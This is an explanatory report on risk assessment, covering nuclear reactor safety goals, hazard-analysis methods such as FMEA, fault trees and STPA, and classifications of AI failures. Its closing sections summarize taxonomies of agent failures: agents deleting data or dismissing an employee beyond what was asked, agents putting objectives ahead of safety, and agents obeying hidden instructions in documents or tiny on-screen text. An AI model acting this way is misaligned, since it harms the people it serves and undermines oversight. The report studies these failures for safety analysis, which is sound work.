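| Both fail | Fails | Cannot return in time | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

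The last two rows add up to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, so power cuts would damage this core about once in 345,000 years. In a real study, analysts repeat this calculation for every initiating event they can identify. They take each safeguard's failure probability from equipment records and from fault trees, which trace a safeguard's failure back to its parts.

Now suppose that both generators stand in the same basement, and that one time in 200 a common-cause failure, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, disables both. The probability that both fail rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0054. The core damage frequency from power cuts rises by a factor of more than 13, to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, though each generator is nearly as reliable as before. That frequency would breach a rule of thumb that the advisory committee supported in 1985, that no single issue or accident should use up more than about 10% of any numerical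 objective.

Analysts divide the work into three levels. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency. Level 2 adds the containment building and estimates the frequency of radioactive releases. For the plant with the shared basement, if containment fails early in one out of ten core damage accidents, the frequency of large early releases from power cuts is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Level 3 adds weather, population and evacuation to estimate deaths. Level 3 studies are much less common, according to Gordon and colleagues, although the NRC's health objectives refer to their results.

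Any event missing from the tree counts as if its frequency were zero. In 1987 the advisory committee listed "inevitable incompleteness" among the limitations of PRA, along with poor data and an imperfect understanding of the physics. Studies now more often include fires, floods, earthquakes and periods when a reactor is shut down, so the estimate for a plant can rise even if the plant has not changed.

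The NRC compares the mean of the uncertain estimates with its objectives. If analysts think 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't show that the estimates differ by a factor of 100. In the 1986 statement, the NRC asked for an estimate of confidence alongside such results. Callan reported that, as of 1997, the staff had not included numerical statements of confidence when using the goals.

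### Core damage and early release as working substitutes

Calculated deaths depend on many uncertain steps after a core melts, so regulators wanted a measure they could check earlier in the chain of events. In 1990 the Commission described a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" in a memo from its secretary (Chilk, 1990, *Implementation of the Safety Goals*). The NRC had dropped this figure in 1986 and now brought it back as staff guidance.

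A limit on releases was harder to set. The 1986 statement had suggested keeping the frequency of large releases below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, but did not define "large". The staff tried several definitions but gave up in 1993, after finding that any of them, at that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

In 1995, the industry's Electric Power Research Institute offered a more usable measure, large early release frequency. The NRC staff's version is the frequency of significant releases that happen before people nearby have evacuated and could therefore cause prompt health effects. In 1997, the staff proposed a guideline of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which, judging by existing PRAs, would be enough to meet the early-death objective. The guideline matches the objective if an average person within a mile of the plant has about a 1 in 20 chance of being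 killed by a large early release, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The two substitutes are used together. Core damage frequency measures how well a plant prevents core damage and is easier to estimate, but Callan warned that using it alone would encourage designers to neglect containment. A plant with a poor containment building could meet both the 10⁻⁴ figure and the health objectives. The 10⁻⁴ figure is also stricter than those objectives, so some plants that the NRC considered safe enough for people living nearby would fail it.

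In 2001 the Commission rejected a revised policy statement that would have included both substitutes, and as of August 2025 the 1986 text was unchanged. That text has no goal for contaminated land, so a reactor accident that kills nobody but forces people out of a region for decades can satisfy both health objectives. The staff pointed out this gap in 1997, using Chernobyl as the example. The Commission considered it again after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, but in 2013 it chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance.

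Other countries have made different choices. Gordon and colleagues find that 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year is a common benchmark for core damage, and several countries apply 10⁻⁴ to existing plants and 10⁻⁵ to new ones. The Netherlands has a limit of 10⁻⁶ for both, while regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no numerical criteria. Countries also define "large release" differently, some by the amount of radioactive cesium released and others by whether people would have to move away for a long time. Two plants with the same large release frequency may therefore pose quite different dangers.

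### Goals, limits and changes in risk

A US reactor can keep its license even if a PRA gives a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴. In the 1990 memo, the Commission said that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the ordinary regulations, most of which concern design and operation. The Commission uses the goals mainly to test whether those regulations are strict enough for plants in general.

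The NRC must ensure adequate protection whatever it costs, but it must weigh costs and benefits before requiring existing plants to make improvements beyond that level. The safety goals indicate how far those improvements should go, and Chilk calls them a definition of "how safe is safe enough". The goals therefore influence regulation even though no plant has to meet them as a condition of its license.

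Regulatory Guide 1.174, which grew out of the staff's 1997 proposals, uses PRA to assess changes in risk at individual plants. For example, an owner who wants to test a pump every six months instead of every three calculates how much this would add to the core damage and large early release frequencies. In the 1997 draft, the staff expected owners of plants with frequencies above 10⁻⁴ for core damage or 10⁻⁵ for large early release to propose only changes that did not increase risk.

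South Korea's regulator, for example, rejects such a change if it adds more than 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year to the plant's core damage frequency. It allows an addition below 10⁻⁶ if the plant's existing frequency is below 10⁻⁴, and assesses cases in between in detail.

When analysts compare a plant's risk before and after a change, some mistakes in the model affect both results equally and cancel out. However, an accident that they left out of the model will be missing from both calculations. Small increases can also add up. Ten changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ add almost 10⁻⁵ in total. Slovakia requires the cumulative effect to stay within its safety goals, and Hungary does not allow plant changes to increase risk.

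The United Kingdom uses two risk figures, much as the US advisory committee proposed in 1980. For a person living off-site, the regulator sets a Basic Safety Level of 10⁻⁴ per year for the risk of death and a Basic Safety Objective of 10⁻⁶ per year. New facilities should at least meet the Level. Operators must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but the regulator will generally not spend its own resources seeking improvements once the risk is below the Objective. For accidents that kill 100 people, the Level is 10⁻⁵ per year and the Objective is 10⁻⁷ per year, both for the whole site.

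Both numbers are targets that inform the regulator's decisions, although the upper one works much like a limit. Two numbers are better than one because they separate a risk that is too high from one that is low enough to leave alone. With one number, a plant just below it appears to need no further work and a plant just above it appears unacceptable, even though the difference between them is usually much smaller than the uncertainty in a PRA.

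### The frequency-consequence curve

Aviation regulators sort failure conditions by severity and then limit the frequency of each class. Designers of new types of reactor often sort accidents by frequency and then limit their consequences. Under an industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020, the classes are:

- **Anticipated operational occurrences:** more than once in 100 plant-years.
- **Design-basis events:** between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years.
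- **Beyond-design-basis events:** between once in 10,000 and once in two million plant-years.

Analysts group similar accident sequences into families and plot each family's frequency against its radiation dose at the site boundary. They compare the points with a target curve that allows higher doses for rarer events. For example, the curve allows a dose of 750 rem over 30 days at a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year. That dose would probably kill someone who received it all at once. The curve is meant to show which events have little margin, so that designers know which equipment matters most. The NRC cautions that the curve is not a regulatory limit.

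The steeper such a curve is, the more strictly it limits large accidents compared with small ones. In 1981 two engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, proposed a curve for property damage in which ten times the damage required a tenth of the frequency. Frequency multiplied by damage is the same everywhere on that line, so one very large accident counts the same as many small ones that do the same total damage. The Dutch limit on accidents that kill more than ten people is much steeper, because ten times as many deaths require a hundredth of the frequency. The limit is 10⁻³/*n*² per year for *n* deaths, so an accident with 100 deaths may occur at most once in ten million years, and one with 1,000 deaths at most once in a billion.

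A curve that tests each family separately does not control the total risk, and neither does aviation's limit on each failure condition. The industry method therefore has a second test, in which analysts add up the risk from all the events and compare the total with the two health objectives, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cancer.

### Part 53 and the state of reform in 2026

The health objectives and core damage frequency were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water. Core damage is a poor measure for some newer designs, such as liquid-fuel reactors, which have no solid core to melt. In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a framework for any type of reactor, in its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The framework took effect on April 29 but is optional, so developers can still apply under the older rules.

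Part 53 gives PRA a larger role without fixing a universal core damage frequency. Its section *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR) requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy associated "risk performance objectives". Applicants propose both the metrics and the objectives, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), which also quotes the NRC as saying that the objectives "do not constitute a real-time requirement". Design-basis accidents remain subject to a fixed, deterministic dose limit of 25 rem, according to another law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

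Letting applicants choose the measure makes sense when designs differ this much, but it makes plants harder to compare and gives applicants a reason to choose measures that favor their design. How much this matters depends largely on which proposals the NRC will accept. The NRC issued draft guidance on this in August 2026, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, and took comments until September 21.

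The NRC is also revising most of its other rules. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which calls for a "wholesale revision" of them, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports. Public meetings in August 2026 covered a broad proposed rule on licensing, oversight and siting. In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from reactor projects of the Energy and Defense departments. Critics feared this would weaken independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, but the NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements. The agency has also lost many of its most experienced staff. That loss matters more under Part 53, because judging an applicant's own risk model takes more expertise than checking a design against a fixed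 rule.

Another change would limit the committee that drafted the 1980 goals mostly to the reviews required by law, and end its power to recommend new rules and get a response within 90 days. The NRC published the rule in November 2026, and it takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the rule, and the Commission can still ask for particular studies. But the committee raised the question of numerical goals on its own initiative in 1979, and the rule would give it less scope to do something similar.

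### Comparing the estimates with the accident record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents caused severe core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year, or one in about 6,700 reactor-years. Fukushima damaged three cores, so counting damaged cores instead of accidents gives five, which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 4,000 reactor-years.

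Core damage frequency is a figure for each reactor, so the average across all reactors should match the number of damaged cores. The number of accidents is more useful for judging how often accidents will happen. It is also more useful for statistics, because the damage to the three Fukushima cores was not independent. A tsunami cut off power and cooling at several reactors together. If three neighboring reactors each had an independent 10⁻⁴ chance of core damage in a year, the probability of all three suffering it in the same year would be only 10⁻¹². PRAs have traditionally treated each reactor separately, and Gordon and colleagues report that Fukushima increased interest in assessing whole sites.

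The table shows how unlikely three accidents would be if the true average frequency were lower than the observed frequency, assuming that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate.

| True frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Probability of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the WASH-1400 estimate) | 1 | 8% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 32% |
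| 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 58% |

The record is therefore compatible with an average of 10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year but hard to reconcile with 10⁻⁵. A fleet that had always met the newer benchmark of 10⁻⁵ would almost certainly have had fewer accidents. With 400 reactors running, a rate of 10⁻⁴ would mean an average of one accident every 25 years, and 10⁻⁵ would mean one every 250 years.

This does not show that any particular PRA is wrong, because the record combines designs and regulators that differ greatly, and no US plant has a reactor like Chernobyl's. The United States alone has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The observed rate also depends on which accidents are counted, and would be higher if it included partial fuel melts at early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit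 in 1966.

Reactors have also changed since the early accidents, partly because of them. The evidence that they have become safer comes more from these engineering changes than from the accident count. Two of the three accidents happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the 16,000 since. Even if the accident rate had been constant, there would be about a 10% chance of at least two of the three falling in the first fifth of the record.

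The historical record does provide evidence against low estimates that cover only some causes of accidents. A PRA limited to equipment failures inside the plant can be accurate about those failures and still greatly underestimate the total, because floods and earthquakes also damage cores. Anyone who compares a calculated 10⁻⁵ with the historical rate needs to know which events the analysts included.

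Core damage is also a poor measure of how much harm an accident does. At Three Mile Island the containment building held and little radiation escaped, while Chernobyl released a large amount before people nearby had left. Fukushima arguably falls outside the NRC's definition of a large early release, because authorities had begun to evacuate the area before the largest releases, but it still contaminated land and displaced people for years.

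## How do engineers find and classify failures before a system is used?

A probabilistic risk assessment includes only the accidents that someone has already thought of. Engineers have several methods for identifying possible accidents, which start from the system's functions, its parts, the harm, or the commands that pass between parts.

Where engineers start an analysis affects which failures they find. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, for example, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) analyzed an automatic braking system that detects obstacles with a camera and a radar. A controller estimates the chance of a collision and warns the driver. If the driver does not respond, the system applies the brakes and cuts engine power.

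### Starting from the function

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list what a system is supposed to do and ask what would happen if each function were lost, wrong, late or unrequested. They can do this first because it doesn't require a design.

| Deviation | What the car does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Does not brake for a stopped truck | Collision at full speed unless the driver brakes |
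| Wrong | Brakes too weakly, or harder on one side | Collision at lower speed, or a skid into the next lane |
| Late | Brakes half a second late, after another seven meters at 50 km/h | Collision that earlier braking would have prevented |
| Unrequested | Brakes hard in flowing traffic | The car behind runs into it |

The engineers then assign a severity class to each effect, much as aviation regulators do. They rate a latent loss separately from one that a dashboard light reveals, because a driver who sees the light can take more care.

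A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, works in a similar way. A leader takes a team of five or six analysts through the design specification. They look for ways the system could deviate from it, using prompts such as "more", "less", "early" and "reverse".

These methods are good at finding the effects of failures but provide little information about their causes. A blocked camera, a dead chip and a badly trained obstacle detector all appear as a "lost" function. Analysts also miss failures of any function they forget to list, such as releasing the brakes after the danger has passed.

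### Working up from the parts

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide the system into parts and ask how each one could fail, why, and what would happen as a result. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists FMEA among the basic tools of safety-critical design.

One row of the FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues covers the switch from automatic to manual braking. The failure mode is that manual braking does not activate, the cause is a defect in how the software handles queued events, and the effect is a possible crash. The analysis has 21 rows, and most causes are software faults, faulty interfaces or missing services.

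Because analysts go through every part, they find small failures that a general discussion would overlook. But they consider one failure at a time, so they can miss combinations of failures. The severity rating also depends on how far they trace a failure's effects. In this FMEA, faulty readings from the radar and camera count as only moderately severe, because the stated effect is that the driver gets no warning. An earlier analysis of the same system traced the loss of the obstacle signal through to a collision and rated it catastrophic.

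### Why multiplied scores mislead

Many teams score each failure mode for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Sulaman and colleagues used scales from 1 to 5, so the highest possible risk priority number was 125.

| Failure mode | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual braking does not activate | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
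| Warning does not appear | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Radar and camera give faulty readings | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Attacker impersonates a sensor | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The attack has the highest severity score but the lowest priority of all 21 failure modes, below a missing dashboard warning. The study calls this result misleading.

The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Engineers could label the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing their order. The attack would then score 16 × 1 × 3 = 48 and the missing warning 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, which would reverse their ranking without any new information about the car.

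Multiplication also distorts the probabilities. The study's scale runs from 0.01% to 50%, a factor of 5,000, but the scores differ by at most a factor of five. Only 30 of the numbers from 1 to 125 are possible products, so very different failures often get the same one.

People can also misread the scales. In the study's definition, a detection score of 5 means that existing checks will almost certainly catch the cause, but in its worked example, high scores mean that the cause is hard to catch. Under the written definition, the manual braking failure would score 40 instead of 80.

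Teams can avoid most of these problems by looking at the most severe failures first, whatever the product of their ratings, and by using estimated probabilities where they have them.

### Working down from the harm

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for an obstacle", and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together to cause the event, and add the probabilities when any one failure is enough. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small.

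Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000. The car brakes if either sensor detects the obstacle, so it fails to brake only if both miss. If the misses are independent, this happens with probability 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million obstacles.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a shared cause that blinds both, such as a snowstorm. The shared cause contributes 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability that both sensors miss an obstacle. The remaining, independent misses contribute (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 9 × 10⁻⁹, which is negligible. The car now misses one obstacle in 200,000, about 500 times as many as before.

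| Design | Probability that every sensor misses |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, independent misses | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two sensors, 5% of misses shared | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Same, with a third sensor that the shared cause also blinds | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two sensors, each ten times better, 5% of misses shared | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two original sensors, 0.5% of misses shared | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A third sensor therefore adds almost no protection unless it can detect obstacles through the snowstorm. Even if only one miss in 10,000 had a shared cause, the car would fail to detect obstacles twice as often as a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts.

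Engineers who wrongly assume that the sensors fail independently may also try to fix the wrong part of the car. Suppose the brakes fail once in a million demands. If the sensors were independent, the brakes would account for 99% of the failures to stop. If 5% of misses are shared, the sensors account for more than 80%.

When either sensor can trigger braking, a false detection by one is enough to cause unwanted braking. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false stops much rarer, but a miss by either sensor then prevents braking. The probability of missing an obstacle rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 40 times that of the original design. Engineers need a fault tree for each hazard because a change that helps with one can make the other worse.

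Learned components are especially likely to fail from a shared cause. Two neural networks trained on the same images may both fail to recognize a pedestrian in an unusual costume, even if they run on separate computers. In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, Valiaveedu (2026) treats AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence, and recommends pairing an AI controller with a simpler, rule-based system that takes over when risk rises. In the car, this system could trigger the brakes at a certain radar distance and closing speed. It would help only if it failed in different circumstances from the network.

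Newer work on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also assumes independence. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a formula for the risk that remains after safeguards. It treats the terms that raise the risk as independent and leaves their correlation to later work. Judging by the snowstorm example, correlation could change the result by orders of magnitude.

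A fault tree also needs a probability for every branch, and nobody has one for an undiscovered mistake in software or training. Valiaveedu suggests running a network on inputs from each part of its expected range and recording how often it fails. This is practical for a controller that reads a few temperatures, but not for a network that reads camera images, which have millions of pixels and no simple range to divide.

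### Looking for unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts look for dangerous commands, whether or not any part has broken. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. Applied to the braking system, they are:

1. Analysts name the losses to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as closing in on an obstacle without slowing. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint: the car must slow when it closes in on an obstacle.
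2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the driver, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For every command, they ask whether it could be dangerous if a controller did not give it, gave it when it should not, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long.
4. They work out why each unsafe command might happen, or why a correct command might have no effect.

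In the system that Sulaman and colleagues describe, a timely response from the driver resets the automatic braking. Suppose a driver responds to the warning by pressing the brake pedal too lightly. The controller registers a response and resets the automatic braking, and the car hits the truck ahead. The sensors, software and brakes all worked as specified, so an analyst who looks only for broken parts may find nothing wrong. An analyst using STPA would identify that automatic braking can stop too soon, and then ask what the controller should count as a response.

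STPA does not use probabilities because analysts assume the worst conditions around the car, so it cannot show whether the light pedal press matters more than the snowstorm. The result also depends on the diagram. If an analyst leaves out the mechanic who disconnects a sensor, the analysis will miss that mechanic's mistakes. A learned obstacle detector is usually one box on the diagram, so STPA can show why missing a pedestrian is dangerous but not why the network missed one.

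### How much the methods overlap

One researcher in the 2017 study had already applied STPA to the braking system. Another then carried out the FMEA without looking at those results. Each spent about the same amount of time.

The FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, including 13 that both found. Eight of the 30 distinct hazards appeared only in the FMEA and nine only in STPA, so each method missed more than a quarter of the known hazards. The study concluded that the two methods gave similar results overall.

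The overlap between two analyses gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, just as biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two surveys. The FMEA found 13 of STPA's 22 hazards, or 59%. If it also found 59% of all hazards, there were about 36, and both analysts missed about six. The true number is probably higher, since a hazard that one analyst misses is likely to be hard for another to find.

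This comparison covered one system with one analyst per method, so some of the difference may come from the analysts rather than the methods. Earlier comparisons had favored STPA more strongly. In one, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA identified every cause in the existing fault trees, plus others. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers had taken part in many of those comparisons.

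In practice, engineers should use more than one method. In the NHTSA study of ordinary brakes, Becker and colleagues used HAZOP and the first part of STPA to find hazards, then a functional FMEA and the second part of STPA to find causes. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) also considers combining methods for automatic emergency braking. A guide to safety methods from the German carmakers' association VDA (2025) covers FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and common-cause analysis.

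### From a class to a requirement

Once engineers have listed the hazards, they need to decide how much work to put into each one. Three widely used standards set requirements based on a hazard's class, each in a different way.

| Standard | What determines the class | Classes | What the class requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E (US military systems) | Severity and probability of an accident | High, serious, medium or low risk | Acceptance by a more senior official when the risk is higher |
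| IEC 61508 (electronic safety systems in industry) | How much the safety function must reduce the risk | Safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 | Fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands at level 1 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4; stricter development methods at higher levels |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Severity, exposure and controllability | Automotive levels A to D, or no special level | Stricter development methods at higher levels; at D, a target for random hardware failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour |

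MIL-STD-882E uses a risk matrix with four severity categories, from catastrophic to negligible, and probability levels from frequent to improbable. A hazard that could be catastrophic counts as a medium risk even at the "improbable" level. For software, the standard replaces probability with how much control the software has over the hazard. Software that can cause an accident with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the most thorough checks.

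IEC 61508 starts from the gap between the existing risk and a tolerable one. Suppose a car without automatic braking would have a serious collision once in 50 years, and the tolerable rate is once in 100,000 years. Automatic braking must then prevent all but one in 2,000 of these collisions, which puts it at level 3. Engineers can use failure data to show that the hardware meets this figure. For the software, they rely on stricter development methods, as in aviation. Safety engineers call this "production excellence", according to Khlaaf.

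ISO 26262 does not ask how likely a part is to fail, so engineers can set the level before they choose any parts. They grade severity from 1 to 3, exposure to the dangerous situation from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that few people could avert the harm. The standard's table works as if they added the three grades: a total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs no special level. These grades for the braking system are invented:

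| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hard braking on a motorway | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| No braking for a pedestrian, attentive driver | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | None |
| No braking for a pedestrian, driverless car | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |

When a human driver can still brake, a car needs less protection against a failure to brake than against unwanted braking. Removing the driver raises the level of protection needed against a failure to brake, even if the software stays the same. A carmaker that moves a braking system from an ordinary car to a driverless one therefore can't keep the old classification.

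Adding these grades is easier to defend than multiplying scores in an FMEA. Each step in exposure or controllability is very roughly a tenfold change, so adding steps is like multiplying probabilities. Severity has no such scale, and deciding how many injuries equal one death is a value judgment.

### Do these methods suit machine learning?

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees do not suit machine learning. Engineers developed them for hardware, where each part has a known function and a measured failure rate. Machine learning failures are systematic, and the most important ones may appear only when several parts interact. She thinks the term "software FMEA" has misled AI developers, because it usually refers to analysis of low-level code in industrial controllers and programmable chips.

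She would still use FMEA for hardware, but as part of a wider analysis of the whole system, modeled on MIL-STD-882E and supplemented with STPA and safety cases. Because the dangers depend on how people use a model, she wants a separate assessment for each application. Her example is a skin cancer detector that is more likely to miss cancers in patients with darker skin, although no part has broken, because its training images include too few of them.

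Khlaaf also criticizes methods from computer security. Security specialists protect a system from its surroundings, while safety engineers try to keep it from causing harm. In her view, AI developers who "red team" a language model by trying to provoke harmful answers are doing something closer to stress testing. Such testing can find failures, but it doesn't rank them or trace their causes.

Her objection applies more to the scores in an FMEA than to the list of failure modes, which analysts can write without knowing failure rates. In the 2017 braking study, the analyst guessed a 10% likelihood for the manual braking failure because the component was complex. But the same FMEA listed eight hazards that STPA had missed, in a system where most of the causes were software faults.

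Khlaaf's preferred method has a similar problem. Her risk table requires a frequency for each hazard, but she says determining the probability of AI failures is an unsolved problem. MIL-STD-882E assesses software by how much control the software has, which would avoid this problem, but her table does not use that approach.

Users of adapted methods reply that FMEA was never only for hardware. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, an industry standard, applies to "any product, process, or software". In *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply FMEA to model development instead of the finished model. For the braking system, a failure mode could be "annotators do not label partly hidden pedestrians". A team can measure how often that happens by rechecking a sample of labels, which it cannot do for an unknown flaw inside the network. This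 answers the complaint about missing failure rates well, but a model can still behave badly after a careful development process.

A follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), concedes that traditional techniques often work poorly on learned components. It calls the adapted method "proven", but that is the developers' judgment of their own work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) widens the analysis to tools, people and governance, and links each failure mode to causes, warning signs and controls. The failure modes include a change in the documents a model searches, and the causes include unclear rules about whom to alert when something goes wrong. Because its scope is so broad, this analysis differs from Khlaaf's system-level analysis mainly in where the analyst starts.

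In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to general-purpose AI software that generates images from text. They looked at data processing, the combination of the image model with other models, and use. Both methods uncovered social and ethical risks as well as functional ones, although neither was designed for that. Many of the problems came from interactions between models, users and development teams, so testing the image model alone could have missed them.

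*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly argues that a system containing several AIs can become dangerous even if each one operates exactly as its developers trained it to. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to turn hazards into rules. One rule is that safeguards must always match or exceed the abilities of the model in use. If they fall behind, the operator must strengthen them or restrict the model. This requirement is useful, but someone still has to measure the model's abilities to know whether the system meets it.

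Mylius finds that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss, though he does not claim that only STPA can find them. He tested it on safeguards for an AI system inside a company and compared the results with an outline that was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding something new was easy. To show that the method takes a manageable amount of work, he cites a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and judged that finding the defects they uncovered earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They made that judgment in hindsight, and the incidents concerned reliability, not injuries.

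When Mylius wrote in 2025, the companies that build the most capable models did not describe any systematic method of hazard analysis in their safety frameworks, though some mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts.

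## How have the failures of AI systems been classified?

Developers who do no systematic hazard analysis can still consult published lists of AI failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that such lists are multiplying, although most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Classifications of AI failures sort them by different properties. If an AI agent deletes the wrong database, one analyst might record the cause (an accident, with no attacker), another the mechanism (the agent did not check which database it was deleting), and others the effect (lost data) or who suffered (the customers). The classifications also differ in how they are made. Some analysts reason from what a system does to how it might fail, as in a functional hazard assessment, while others collect and group past failures.

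### Microsoft's lists of failure modes

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, sorted 17 failure modes by cause. Eleven involve an attacker, such as someone who slips false examples into the training data. The other six occur without an attacker, when a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". One of these is "side effects", as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box. Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compiled the list from research papers and revised it after consulting 23 outside partners and others.

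The six accidental modes describe different kinds of things. "Side effects" refers to what a robot does to its surroundings, "common corruption" to a flaw in the input, such as fog in an image, and "incomplete testing" to a lapse by the developers. If a robot breaks a vase because nobody tested the robot in a furnished room, the failure fits both "side effects" and "incomplete testing".

The attacks on the list received more follow-up. In 2020 Microsoft worked with the research organization MITRE and 11 others on a catalog of attacks that became MITRE ATLAS, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

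*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, classifies 27 failure modes of AI agents by whether they concern safety or security and whether they are new with agents.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 4 modes, such as an agent that puts its objective ahead of people's safety | 6 modes, such as an attacker adding a malicious agent to a team |
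| Already known, but worse with agents | 7 modes, such as misinterpreted instructions | 10 modes, such as instructions hidden in a document that the agent reads |

The team interviewed outside developers, consulted groups across Microsoft, tested existing agents and considered designs that nobody had built yet. It calls the work a failure mode and effects analysis, but the published list has no scores for severity, probability or difficulty of detection. Their absence matters little, because multiplying such scores can be misleading. The listed effects also don't help a developer set priorities, because all six new security modes have the same six effects, from "user harm" to "agent denial of service".

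The distinction between safety and security failures is also hard to apply. Bryan and colleagues define a security failure as a loss of the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, and a safety failure as one that typically harms users or society. In their example of "excessive agency", a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee and the agent dismisses the employee. They classify this as a security failure, although there is no attacker and the harm falls on a person. In another example, an agent that must add entries to a nearly full database deletes all the existing ones to make room. They classify this as a safety failure that is new with agents. It closely resembles the 2019 example of the robot and the vase, so it is new only compared with generative AI systems that do not act as agents, which is the comparison they chose.

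Microsoft revised the list in June 2026. According to *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the first version was largely forward-looking, while the second draws on 12 months of attacks by Microsoft's own testers on deployed agents. The tests confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but the announcement does not list them. Microsoft added seven categories, including one for on-screen text that is too small for people to read but that an agent obeys. Another new category, "goal hijacking", covers some cases that would have fallen under "agent compromise" in the first version, so counts made with the two versions are not comparable.

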